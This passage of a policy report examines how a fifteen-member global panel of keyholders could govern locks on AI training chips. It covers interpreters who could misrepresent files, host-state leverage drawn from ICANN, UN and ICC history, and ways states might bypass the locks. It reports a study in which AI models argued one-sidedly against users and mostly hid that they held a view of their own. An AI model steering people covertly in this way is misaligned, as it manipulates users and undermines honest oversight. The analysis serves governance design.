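Curato and colleagues found that the quality of translation varied widely. One evaluator saw translators reduce members' long speeches to a single sentence, because time had run out or the member had not paused. A South Asian member recalled a woman whose translator gave opinions that were not hers, which the member noticed only because they knew Hindi. On a panel of fifteen, a keyholder may be the only speaker of a language, in which case nobody else in the meeting could tell if the translator misrepresented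 them.

English-speaking members seemed more confident and appeared to dominate the conversation, while several others said they felt intimidated. In one session the organisers asked members to use an automatically translated spreadsheet to compare the results of the COP26 climate summit with their own declaration. An English-speaking member objected that this was unfair to the others, who had been unable to follow the summit in the English-language press. The facilitator gave everyone more time and let them reply later on WhatsApp.

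Members also trusted the experts more than one another. Many described the assembly as a classroom, and a member from Central Africa said they would accept answers only from experts or facilitators. Language was probably not the main cause, since most experts had recorded their talks in advance and members had little chance to question them. Politeness was also a factor. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group.

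Both habits would weaken a keyholder panel. The threshold of ten is supposed to require ten separate judgements, but if all fifteen people rely on one briefing and nobody likes to disagree, their decisions may all reflect the same judgement.

### Professional interpreters in Europe

Cordier's *Using the Conference on the Future of Europe* (2025) is the most detailed study of how people deliberate through interpreters. Cordier observed the 2021 panel on democracy, values and security, without taking part, over two weekends in person and one online. The sessions included the full panel of about 200 people and five discussion groups of fifteen, each limited to five languages.

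Interpretation slowed the discussion, and the interpreters' neutral voices hid speakers' anger or sarcasm. Participants had to talk at a moderate pace and stay seated at a microphone. Cordier describes an unexpected benefit of this, "equalization in boredom," in which confident speakers find it harder to take over because everyone has to wait for a turn.

Writing caused more trouble than speech. A facilitator typed each group's proposals into a spreadsheet, and Google Translate turned them into the group's other languages. In one group, a Romanian moderator listened to French speakers through an interpreter and typed their proposals in Romanian, which the software translated back into French. The word "égalité" (equality) came back as "émancipation". Keyholders would sign a written document, so a similar error could end up in the text they approve.

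The equipment sometimes failed as well. Facilitators sometimes needed half an hour to solve technical problems before a group could begin, and a 77-year-old Hungarian was cut off from the discussion because he could not get the interpretation to work. Cordier worked alone and understood only four of the 24 languages without help. He aimed to show that such problems occur and makes no claim about how often.

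Jones and colleagues, who evaluated all four panels, called the interpreters' work excellent but noticed the slower pace. People tended to make statements instead of replying to one another. When several speakers in a row shared a language, they often forgot to pause for the interpreter. The evaluators suggested holding some early sessions in a single language to put people at ease. That would suit a panel of 200 better than one of fifteen, where such a session might be just two people from the same country talking privately.

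DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026) gives a more enthusiastic account. Its author watched a panel of 150 people in Brussels in late 2025 and interviewed three interpreters. Each discussion group had about a dozen members, who stayed together throughout and used three or four languages. The interpreters thought citizens generally kept up, and one said she had no sense of national interests clashing. Another liked that interpretation prevents people from interrupting each other.

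DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, and the interpreters were working for the institution that ran the panel, so some of the praise needs discounting, but their criticism is easier to trust. Heidi Rannik, who interprets into Estonian, said that the online sessions were much less active and people needed a lot of prompting. She also said that sound and connections failed, and that editing a shared document with people you cannot see "doesn't really work". Keyholders would have to do that unless the panel flew them to a meeting for every decision.

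The European panels show that people without a common language can work together when they have professional interpreters and enough time. A panel of fifteen is the size of one of Cordier's discussion groups, but its eight languages would exceed the limit of five per group. Splitting the panel would reduce the number of languages in each group, but people from neighbouring countries would tend to end up together, and each group would hear different arguments.

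### Changing a vote without touching a key

Suppose that three of the fifteen keyholders use English, two each use Mandarin, Hindi, Spanish, Arabic and Swahili, and one each uses Indonesian and Bengali. Direct interpretation between every pair of languages would cover 56 directions. Interpreting everything through English would cover only 14, seven into English and seven out of it. The EU also uses intermediate languages for combinations that few interpreters can handle. But a remark in Bengali would then pass through two interpreters before reaching a Swahili speaker. If each interpreter preserves a crucial point 95% of the time, it reaches the listener intact about 90% of the time.

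A dishonest interpreter is a more serious danger. The hardware can confirm that a keyholder signed a particular file, but not that the Swahili summary matches the English original. If testers reported in English that they could not rule out a dangerous ability, an interpreter could write in Swahili that they did rule it out, and a keyholder could sign in good faith without anyone stealing a key or making a threat.

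One interpreter could mislead one or two people this way. A single company that supplied all seven translations could mislead twelve, enough to approve or block any job. If each language had a separate supplier, an attacker would have to corrupt three suppliers to block a job and five to approve one. Separate suppliers would not help if the English summary were slanted, because all fifteen keyholders would depend on it.

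The panel could have each signature cover the translated text as well as the original. Anyone could later prove which translation a keyholder had read. This would deter some cheating, but the training run might be over before anybody checked.

### What machines get wrong

Machine interpretation is cheap and available at any hour. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems with fourteen professional interpreters and twelve advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. The material included a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Two experts counted the errors, treating five minor ones as equal to one that distorted or lost the main point of a passage.

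The best system outperformed 22 of the 26 people on one half of the speech and 21 on the other. No system outperformed more than ten people on the interview. Two of the five systems did worse than every person on all the material.

People and machines also made different mistakes. In the second half of the speech, the best system left out no minor details, while the eight best humans each left out about six. But the system seriously distorted the meaning four times, compared with about once for each of those humans. Distortion is worse for a keyholder, who may notice a gap and ask about it but has no warning when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

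Ding tested the systems on one speech and one interview in February 2026, so newer systems may do better. But English and Chinese are among the easiest languages for machines because there is so much text to train on, and many keyholders would speak languages with far less.

Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested written translation in 36 languages, using sentences related to Covid-19. They asked people to check samples from four languages for critical errors, such as translations that were incomprehensible or misleading:

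| Translated into English from | Sentences with a critical error |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2.4% |
| Lingala | 7.1% |
| Eritrean Tigrinya | 6.6–11.3% |
| Dinka | 38–60% |

The ranges reflect differences between evaluators or between systems, and the samples were small, with only 42 sentences for Hindi and Dinka. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 7.1%, forty sentences of questions from a Lingala speaker would contain at least one critical error about 95% of the time. Translation out of English, which the keyholder would need to read a company's file, is usually harder than translation into English, and its automatic quality scores were generally lower.

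Some errors reversed the meaning. A Kanuri sentence about Turkey seizing ventilators bound for Spain came out as Turkey sending them there. OpenAI's content filters also withheld more than a quarter of the translations from Lingala, so a keyholder's objection might never reach the others. Quality could also change between versions. Google's scores for Somali into English fell sharply between 2023 and 2025 and then recovered, so a panel that relied on such a service would need to keep using the version it had tested. Bansal and colleagues did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which may make fewer mistakes.

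### When the system under review does the translating

An AI company might offer the panel free translation by its own model. Keyholders would then rely on the model for much of what they read about the company, and perhaps about the model's further training. There seems to be no published test of whether a model slants its translations in that situation.

The closest evidence is about advice from AI models. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including questions about how much authority AI systems should have. Each model first had to choose a side, and then a user asked it for help thinking the question through. When the user leaned the other way, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the two agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that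 the model had a view of its own.

When Pradhan and colleagues told the models in the same experiment to argue for a particular side, all six did so with almost no trace of their own preference. Translation is a similarly narrow instruction, so a model may carry it out faithfully. The danger is greater when a keyholder asks the model to summarise the file or explain what a risk means, because that is much closer to advice.

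Translation isn't always neutral, though. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025), which used European Parliament speeches and 420 language pairs, found that machine translation can be biased towards a political party. In *We're Cooked!* (2026), Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov asked eight models to translate recipes without naming the target language. Describing someone as an "enemy" or a "neighbour" affected the models' behaviour, and users received no sign that a political judgement might be involved. Neither study looked at cases where a model's own interests were at stake.

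Using a competitor's model would only reverse the conflict of interest, because the competitor might gain from a refusal. The panel would do better to run an openly available model on its own machines and fix the version before any request arrives, so that neither company could alter it to suit a particular request. The model might be weaker in small languages, so a person would still have to check the translation. Software cannot yet do this check alone. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (2026) reports that existing tools perform about half as well as humans at finding translation errors, based on a small test covering four language directions.

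### Fifteen people, one urgent request

Even with perfect translation, fifteen people scattered around the world are hard to gather. The 2021 assembly ran its small groups in at least ten time slots and brought everyone together only on Saturdays at 12:00 UTC. Some members travelled late at night to places with electricity and an internet connection, and others borrowed generators. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to join her host and translator, then went back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the translator to come to their home because of a curfew. Some members still missed part of the discussion when their connection dropped. An urgent request to keyholders would also come without notice, whereas these sessions were scheduled.

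Suppose a company asks at 18:00 UTC on a Tuesday in December for permission to resume a halted training run. The fifteen keyholders from the earlier example live in these places:

| Home | Keyholders | Local time |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 1 | 12:00 |
| Ohio and Colombia | 2 | 13:00 |
| Nigeria | 1 | 19:00 |
| Egypt | 1 | 20:00 |
| Iraq, Kenya and Tanzania | 3 | 21:00 |
| India | 2 | 23:30 |
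| Bangladesh | 1 | 00:00 |
| Western Indonesia | 1 | 01:00 |
| China and the Philippines | 3 | 02:00 |

If everyone is awake from 07:00 to 22:00 local time, eight keyholders can answer immediately, two short of the threshold. Three more wake up at 23:00 UTC. Ten signatures are possible after five hours, but only if nearly all of the first eight sign before going to bed. Three of those eight would have just an hour to read the file, and somebody would have to translate it right away.

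A proper discussion takes longer. The only hour when all fifteen are awake starts at 13:00 UTC, so they could first meet on Wednesday, 19 hours after the request. An hour gives each person four minutes to speak, or two if the interpreter has to wait for the speaker to finish. If someone asks a question that needs a written answer, the panel would have to meet again on Thursday and could decide about 44 hours after the request.

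A two-day wait is tolerable before a training run that may last for months, but it is far too long in an emergency. By comparison, OpenAI's own system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. Between 21:00 and 23:00 UTC, only the three keyholders in the Americas would normally be awake. An alarm could wake the others, but not if their phone batteries were dead.

Absences also tend to come in groups, so the earlier estimate that they would block only about one request in 440 is optimistic. If a network failure cuts off a country with two keyholders, the chance of a request being blocked rises to about one in 29 while the failure lasts. A government could cause such a failure deliberately, without threatening either keyholder.

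### Faster answers and safer silences

Long before a request arrives, the panel's staff could prepare and translate forms with standard questions, such as whether the run is larger than the one already approved and whether an outside assessor has confirmed the repair. Two translators could check each version and test it on people who speak the language. An urgent request would then consist mainly of numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers. But standard questions cannot cover every danger, and whoever writes them also decides what to leave out. Each form would therefore need space for free text, and keyholders would need the right to wait for a human to translate it.

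For live discussion, the panel could give each keyholder two independent interpreters. If each gets a crucial sentence wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 400 sentences. But exactly one will be wrong in nearly one sentence out of ten, so somebody would often have to settle a disagreement. Ding's results suggest pairing a person with a machine, because people mostly omit things and machines mostly distort them, so they are less likely to fail in the same way. Where a language needs two human interpreters, at least one should live outside the keyholder's country, since a government could order two local interpreters to tell the same lie.

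The panel also needs a rule for when too few keyholders answer. If silence counts as refusal, a power cut can hold up a company's work. If it counts as consent, anyone who wants an approval can try to keep keyholders offline. Requiring two thirds of those who answer has a similar flaw, because cutting off six keyholders would reduce the signatures needed from ten to six.

The safest default when keyholders don't answer depends on the request. A new run, or a restart after an emergency halt, should be refused. For a job already running with no reported problems, the keyholders could agree in advance to a single 72-hour extension on the same terms, which would give them three chances to meet during their common hour.

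Any three keyholders from different countries could be allowed to suspend a job for 48 hours, as a backup to the operator's emergency stop. In the example, this would work at any time of day, although late in the evening UTC all three people in the Americas would have to agree. Three bribed keyholders could misuse this power to disrupt a company. If each person could use it only once a year, the panel could impose at most five suspensions a year, or ten days in total. The job would also have to run on short licences that renewed automatically unless three people objected. Whoever operated the renewal service would then hold part of the panel's power.

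## Which country hosts the body, and what power does that give it?

A renewal service needs servers, staff, an office and a bank account. The fifteen keyholders in the last example live in thirteen countries, but the organisation that connects them to the chips might have all of these in one city. The government there could interfere with the panel without contacting any of the keyholders.

### Four things to place

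The founders of a panel would have to choose a country for each of the following, and it need not be the same one:

| What is in the country | What its government can do |
|---|---|
| The body's legal seat | Sue or dissolve it, replace its directors, change the law that governs it |
| Its staff, meetings and money | Order staff to act or stay silent, refuse visas, freeze accounts |
| The machines that store keys or pass on signatures | Cut the power, lock the building, take the machines |
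| The AI chips | Cut the power, take the chips, try to alter or bypass the lock |

Most of these powers are more useful for stopping jobs than for starting them. If a government locks the building that relays signatures, no approval reaches the chips, which has the same effect as six keyholders refusing. To approve a job of its own, the government needs ten working keys. It would find enough in the building if the panel keeps all fifteen signing devices in a vault there, but none if each keyholder keeps a device at home.

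A vault would replace fifteen partial risks with a single large one. The founders would still be tempted to use it, because private citizens lose things and police in their own countries can search their homes.

The country where the body is legally registered can have power over it even without touching the machines. In April 2020 California's attorney general, who supervises charities registered in the state, wrote to ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. The letter urged ICANN to block a private equity firm from buying the organisation that runs .org addresses. ICANN's board refused its consent two weeks later. Many internet users welcomed the result, but no other government's charity regulator had the same standing to intervene.

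### Foreign keyholders, American vaults

ICANN also runs the closest existing thing to a multinational keyholder panel. Computers find websites through the domain name system, the internet's directory. The root zone is the top level of that directory and lists endings such as .com and .uk. Since 2010, digital signatures that all depend on one master key have protected the root zone against forgery. George Michaelson, one of the keyholders, describes the arrangement in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The master key signs a second set of keys, which sign the root zone's contents. Computers around the world that look up addresses then check the chain of signatures.

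The master key never leaves a few tamper-resistant devices, which have no network connection and can destroy the key if someone tries to open them. One set of these devices is in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other is in El Segundo, California. About four times a year, ICANN staff and outside representatives meet at one of the sites for a ceremony that normally produces three months of signatures. The staff follow a published script and stream it online.

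IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the people currently involved (IANA is the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root):

| Role | People | Number needed | Countries and territories | From the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers for Virginia | 7 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Officers for California | 7 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Holders of recovery shares | 7 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Backups | 12 | n/a | 6 | 5 |

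The fourteen officers come from thirteen countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Iceland. When a place falls vacant, IANA considers statements of interest from members of the technical community rather than drawing lots. It excludes anyone directly affiliated with ICANN, with the ICANN affiliate that operates the key, or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. There seems to be no short fixed term, since four of the current officers and share holders have served since 2010.

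A ceremony at either site needs three of seven officers, so blocking it would take five refusals. This threshold favours keeping the internet running over preventing misuse, which is sensible when the routine task is to renew signatures that everybody wants. The panel of fifteen would need a much higher threshold because it would judge whether a job should happen at all.

The officers have less physical control than their title suggests. An officer takes home a metal key to a safe deposit box, but the box and the credential inside it stay in the American facility. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires everything needed to operate the devices to be stored on site. It also publishes the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, so the protection comes almost entirely from the locks and witnesses. ICANN's staff perform the signing.

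The recovery shares don't get around this. Their holders can together rebuild the key that decrypts the backups, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. But the policy forbids anyone to take the encrypted backups of a working master key out of the secure facilities, so five share holders who met in Geneva, for example, would have no backup to decrypt.

So the officers' nationalities make it hard for insiders to use the key secretly, but they do much less to restrain the US government, which could refuse entry to the thirteen foreign officers or send police to drill their way in. Davies (2020), who runs IANA, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design mainly guards against *undetected* access, because IANA can replace a master key once it knows that someone has broken in.

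### What happened in 2020

On 11 February 2020, in the system's tenth year and the day before a ceremony in California, a safe would not open. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, while staff worried that the representatives would have to fly home before it was open. The ceremony took place four days late. The safe was hard to open, but a locksmith with tools and undisturbed access to the room still got in within a couple of days, and a host government could easily arrange the same tools and access.

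Then the pandemic stopped travel. The April ceremony was due in Virginia, and IANA considered postponing it, replacing the representatives who could not come, or drilling open their boxes. It had already drilled the boxes of two representatives who had resigned. IANA set out its options on a mailing list, where Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without their holders present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

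IANA chose a milder version of what Myasoedov feared. It moved the ceremony to California, and four of the seven officers sent four stand-ins in the Los Angeles area what they needed to access the officers' credentials. The stand-ins were all ICANN staff, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. Only seven people entered the facility, while the representatives watched by video and could interrupt. To avoid another meeting that year, the staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three and released them in the usual quarterly portions.

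The ceremony succeeded on the planned date. ICANN consulted the technical community, its board approved the changes, and anyone could watch. During that ceremony, however, employees of one organisation in one city held enough credentials to reach the threshold. Davies wrote that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of emergency.

According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the February 2021 ceremony also produced nine months of signatures, and quarterly signing resumed only that October. A timeline from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, shows that IANA also had to postpone replacing the master key, which it had planned for 2021, because the representatives could not travel.

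A compute panel would need its own emergency rules, and a government might deliberately create the emergency that triggers them. If the rules let staff act for absent keyholders, a host state could refuse the keyholders visas and then order the staff to sign. The root's managers had published procedures for this kind of disaster, but Davies admits that nobody had clearly defined when to use them. The panel's founders could at least limit stand-ins to extending or suspending existing jobs in an emergency, and bar them from approving new ones.

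### The request to move a vault

Some of the people closest to the ceremonies want one of the vaults moved out of the United States. Michaelson, who is Australian, points out on the APNIC blog that having two sites protects against a local disaster, but both are under US jurisdiction, and the US government could prevent foreign representatives from doing their job. He suggests a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System* (Hawker, 2025) made a similar proposal to European network operators, naming Singapore and Switzerland.

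Hawker also identified the obstacle, which is ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016). It requires the operator to be a Californian non-profit under American ownership, to keep all its primary operations and systems in the United States, and to have at least two separate sites there. The contract dates from the day before the US government gave up its supervision of these functions. The vaults, the staff and both parties to the contract stayed in the United States after that supervision ended. The two parties are ICANN and its own affiliate, so they could presumably amend the clause if ICANN's board and community wanted to.

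In April 2025 Michaelson asked an official review of the contract to consider the question. He praised the staff and had no complaint about how they ran the ceremonies, but he objected that other countries had been left to accept a choice made fifteen years earlier, with no way to reopen it. ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review Final Report* (2025) records that the subject was out of scope and that the reviewers would pass his comment to ICANN's board. According to ICANN's *Second IANA Naming Function Review (IFR2)* page, work began in 2026 on the review's recommendations and on "two comments". The page does not identify the comments, but Michaelson's may be one of them.

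The ceremonies have not moved so far. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) shows that the August ceremony took place in El Segundo as usual. The main change of 2026 was a replacement key, which was generated in April 2024 and was due to enter use on 11 October. IANA's *Proposal for a Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would follow it with a key that uses a different algorithm, generated in 2027, and retire the present algorithm in 2029.

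The lesson for a panel's founders is that the first location tends to become permanent. Putting a vault in Singapore at the start is much easier than persuading an organisation that works well to move one there later.

### Why the root key is safer than a compute key would be

If the US government had locked both vaults on 13 August 2026, the day after that ceremony, nothing would have failed for about four and a half months, because the root already had signatures for October to December. Engineers could have used the time to negotiate or to prepare another key. They could also have gone back to running the root without signatures, which Davies listed as a last resort in 2020. With compute licences that last a week, a panel would have seven days at most to respond.

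A more important difference is that the computers that check the root's signatures are spread around the world and belong to thousands of separate organisations. If the US government seized the master key and signed a false version of the root, foreign operators could stop trusting that key and install another. The government couldn't prevent this, though it would be slow and unpleasant. In the latest planned replacement, the new key was scheduled for first use about two and a half years after it was generated.

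With AI compute, the chips in the data centre check the signatures. A state that seized ten keys could use them on chips in its own territory, and the panel could not make those chips accept replacement keys. The root's managers can rely on detecting a break-in because they can act on it afterwards, whereas the panel might only be able to tell the world about it.

### Visas and loyalty checks at the United Nations

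International bodies usually protect themselves with a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host state promises not to interfere with the premises, to admit people who have business there, and to exempt the body from most local law. The United Nations has had one with the United States since 1947. It bars American authorities from obstructing travel by delegates and others on UN business, whatever the relations between their governments and the United States.

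The United States has nevertheless refused visas, citing national security. In 1988 it kept out Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused or revoked the visas of Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 other Palestinian officials before the Assembly's annual meeting. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video.

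The agreement has sometimes held. Also in 1988, the US government tried to close the Palestinian mission to the UN under a new anti-terrorism law. The International Court of Justice advised that the United States had to accept arbitration, and a federal judge in New York then ruled that the law did not override the headquarters agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open.

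For keyholders, the 2025 episode is mildly encouraging. Control over visas gives a host state little power if people can take part from home, and signing is easier to do remotely than giving a speech. But remote signing gives up the main strength of the root-zone ceremonies, where several strangers in the same room watch one another and the staff. If the panel of fifteen had to sign in person, the host could block any job by refusing entry to six people.

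Staff are easier for the host country to pressure than delegates. In 1952 a Senate subcommittee and a federal grand jury questioned Americans who worked for the UN about Communist ties. Some invoked their constitutional right not to answer, and Trygve Lie, the Secretary-General, dismissed them. In January 1953 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans the UN employed or planned to employ. Lie let the FBI take fingerprints inside the UN headquarters. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, removed the agents later that year.

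The UN's staff tribunal ruled that eleven of the dismissals were unlawful and awarded compensation. American politicians objected to paying, but in 1954 the International Court of Justice advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay. The dismissed employees received compensation but did not get their jobs back. The screening continued until a US federal court found it unconstitutional in 1986.

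The United States was both host state and home state to these employees, so it could easily pressure them. A panel could avoid that combination by limiting how many of its staff are citizens of the host country, especially among those who run the signing service. It would still have to protect staff from their home governments. Lie's conduct also suggests that the person in charge matters a great deal, because his cooperation as Secretary-General caused much of the damage.

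### Sanctions from a country that is not the host

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, sits in The Hague. The Dutch government supports it, and the United States has never joined. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against people involved in the court's investigations of Americans and of US allies such as Israel. By the end of that year, the US government had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors.

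The sanctions freeze any property the officials have in the United States, bar them from entering, and prohibit Americans from providing them with services. The ban on services has the widest effect because so many services are American. The chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, said he lost accounts with American travel, shopping and payment companies, and that some banks outside the United States would not deal with him either. Those banks were not subject to the order in the same way, but they depend on access to dollars. The court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

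None of this required Dutch cooperation, so a friendly host would not be enough to protect a keyholder panel. A powerful state elsewhere can still put pressure on the members by cutting off their bank cards. The officials on the list were senior lawyers with salaries and international reputations. A nurse or farmer drawn by lottery would be hurt much more by losing a bank account for refusing to sign.

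However, sanctions punish people and may frighten them into refusing or resigning, but they do not produce a valid signature from someone who will not give one. The court also kept working under sanctions. A panel could prepare by holding money in several currencies and at banks with little American business, paying keyholders some months ahead, and avoiding software that its supplier could switch off. It could not easily avoid American chips and cloud companies, because it would exist to supervise them.

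### Who ran the citizens' assemblies

This panel's lottery is modelled on those of bodies that did not try to be independent of their hosts. Curato and colleagues describe a "Central Circle" of ten people from the founding organisations who were responsible for the strategy and administration of the 2021 Global Assembly. Six of the ten were based in Europe, and most of the money came from there. Regional partners took over some of the administration, and advisory committees commented on the evidence and the design, but no independent board oversaw the organisers.

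The members therefore depended on a small and mostly European group for their timetable, question and staff. Nobody has shown that a European government used this group to influence the members, and governments had little reason to try because the members could only give advice. If the same ten people ran a keyholder panel, officials who wanted to influence it would know whom to approach.

The European citizens' panels are even closer to their host. EU institutions convened them, paid for them, set their topics and received their recommendations. That is reasonable for a consultation, which is meant to advise the institutions that convene it. On a keyholder panel, the same arrangement would let a body with an interest in the result choose the staff who summarise the files. Governments and AI companies would be the obvious funders of a panel, and both have such an interest. An endowment paid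 in advance, or a fee on every locked chip paid directly to the panel, would make it harder for either to threaten the panel's budget after a refusal it disliked.

### Four ways to place the panel

The conventional answer is a neutral country such as Switzerland or Singapore. Both have stable courts, good connections and experience of hosting international organisations, and neither is a great power with much to gain from controlling frontier AI. But small countries are easier for large states to pressure, so the host might still give way to another government's interests.

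With several seats, the result depends on what each site can do alone. Suppose that in any year each host government has a 5% chance of taking control of its site, and that the governments act independently:

| Arrangement | Chance that hosts could stop the service | Chance that hosts could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| One site | 5% | 5% |
| Two sites, either can act alone | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two sites, both must act | 9.75% | 0.25% |
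| Three sites, any two must act | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The root zone has two sites that can each act alone, but one government could close or enter both, so the root zone stays at 5% in each column. Moving one site to Singapore would make a shutdown much less likely but would also give a second government the chance to break in. Davies writes more generally that more facilities mean more places to attack and more buildings to pay for and staff.

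Using three sites, two of which must cooperate, does well in both columns. This applies the keyholders' threshold rule to buildings, and it would suit the service that collects signatures and renews licences. The improvement disappears if one outside state can pressure two of the hosts, so three members of the same military alliance would be a poor choice.

Rotation seems fair and limits how long any host has control. But if the seat moved every year, the panel would face the same 5% risk each year, and ten governments would get a turn over ten years. A host that wanted to misuse its position would also know exactly when its turn would begin. Rotation would suit meetings better than machines, because moving equipment is itself risky. Under IANA's policy, if staff lose track of a device carrying a new master key between sites, they must treat the key as compromised and never use it. Davies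 adds that rotating among more vaults leaves each one idle for longer, which gives an intruder more time.

A body with no fixed seat would have no headquarters to raid. The keyholders would sign at home, software on servers in many countries would collect the signatures, and staff would work wherever they lived. Davies wondered in 2020 whether the root should move in this direction, relying more on sharing the key mathematically and less on flying people to a vault. But a legal entity must still employ the staff, rent the servers, hold the money and answer lawsuits, and in practice it will be registered in a particular country. Without a treaty, the keyholders would have no claim to immunity from their own governments.

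The best combination is probably a treaty body with its legal seat in a small neutral state, a signing service spread over three countries that are not allies, and devices that stay with the keyholders. Meetings could rotate. This arrangement would cost more than a single office in Geneva and take longer to repair.

### The country where the chips stand

Wherever the founders place everything else, the chips will be in some country's territory, and for the largest training runs that will often be the United States or China. That country can stop a job by switching off the electricity or arresting the operators, and no lock prevents this. If it only wanted to delay a company, it could cut the connection between the panel and the data centre and wait for the licence to expire.

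The harder case is a state that wants a job to run after the panel has refused. Here the location of the panel does help a little:

| Arrangement | What the state with the chips gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Panel also in that state | Can order the staff, close the service and take any stored keys |
| Neutral seat | Must use sanctions or diplomacy against the host |
| Three sites, two must act | Must influence two other governments |
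| Rotating seat | May get a turn as host |
| No fixed seat | Must find the keyholders and servers separately |

A state that cannot get ten signatures could try to break the lock. Tamper-resistant hardware would make this harder, because opening the enclosures carelessly would ruin the chips. Suppose the data centre has fifty thousand chips and a team learns to open each enclosure safely, but needs 20 hours for each one, the time it took to drill ICANN's safe. The work would take a million hours, or about six months for a thousand technicians working a normal week. Foreign inspectors or satellites might notice, and other countries could respond before the run began.

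But the state could practise on some of the chips. The root's managers guard only a handful of devices, so an attacker who ruined them would have nothing left to steal. A state that ruined a thousand chips out of fifty thousand while learning would lose only 2% of them. Once its team had found a method, others could automate it. As Ansari warned, nobody has yet finished the research needed to resist a state in this position.

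Removing the lock through a software update would also be cheaper than opening the chips. Chipmakers send out signed updates to correct faults, and a chip that accepts the maker's signature could accept this one too. A government could order a chipmaker in its own country to write the update, perhaps secretly, and unlock every chip at once. The United States could do this with chips designed in California, but China would find it difficult. Other countries also have less leverage over the United States, since they could threaten to withhold machinery or manufacturing but not the leading chip designs.

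The founders could close part of this gap by making the chips accept an update to the lock only if both the manufacturer and the keyholders had signed it. This rule would have to be built into the hardware before the chips left the factory, because afterwards the manufacturer would need only one government's permission to leave it out.

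## By what authority would a global panel act, and who would accept it?

A state with AI chips on its territory could override a global panel's refusal, so the panel would need governments and companies to accept its decisions. The citizens' assemblies offer little guidance on how to win that acceptance, because nobody had to follow their advice.

### What happened to the advice

The 2021 Global Assembly took its declaration to the COP26 summit in Glasgow. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, describe seven of its statements as high-level and one sentence long each. In one, the assembly called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance" and told all governments to enforce it. Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the assembly's members.

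Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, so she does not oppose citizens' assemblies in general, but she and Verhulst want money to go to local assemblies rather than global ones. There seems to be no independent study of how delegates at COP26 used the declaration. Such a study would be difficult, because a government that already supported the Paris Agreement could welcome the declaration without changing anything.

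The 2026 assembly's recommendations appear in the Global Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*, alongside separate studies of farming, cities, health and identity. No government or UN body seems to have published a formal reply, but the assembly ended less than nine months ago, and food policy rarely changes that quickly.

The European panels had a better chance, because the institutions that could act on their advice had set them up. The Conference on the Future of Europe finished in May 2022 with 49 recommendations and more than 300 proposals. A year later, Petit (2023), an analyst at the European Policy Centre, found little follow-up. The Council, which represents national governments, had done almost nothing. The European Parliament had focused on treaty changes linked to several of the recommendations. The Commission had mainly reused the format, holding three new panels in which about 450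 citizens made 67 recommendations. Petit warned that the institutions could ignore these or pick the ones that suited their existing plans.

The panel on food waste shows how late in the policy process citizens could be involved. According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Assessing the European Citizens' Panels* (2023), the Commission's public consultation closed in August 2022, the panel met from December 2022 to February 2023, and the Commission published its measure in July 2023. Officials told the researchers that they hoped for new ideas, or at least a check on whether their own thinking matched the public's. The researchers worried that the panels might not survive the 2024 European elections. The Commission has held more panels since the elections, but they are still advisory.

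National assemblies have achieved more. Vergne writes in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that France has implemented over 60% of the 149 proposals from its 2019–20 citizens' convention on climate. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cite the Irish assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to successful referendums. Both countries had a government that could turn the advice into law, though France's has not carried out every proposal. No world government exists to act on a global assembly's advice.

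### From advice to a signature

Officials can ignore an advisory assembly that reaches a bad conclusion, but the keyholders' decisions take effect directly. If six of the fifteen wrongly refuse to sign, the chips stay locked, and a company may lose months of work or a hospital may wait longer for a useful model. If ten wrongly sign, a dangerous run can start. The people these mistakes could harm will want to know what gives fifteen strangers the right to decide.

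The lottery itself does not give them that right. A juror's power comes from the law that created the court, and the draw only settles who will use it. A keyholder panel would likewise need a legal basis, and there are four obvious candidates:

| Legal basis | Whom it would bind | Who could end or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
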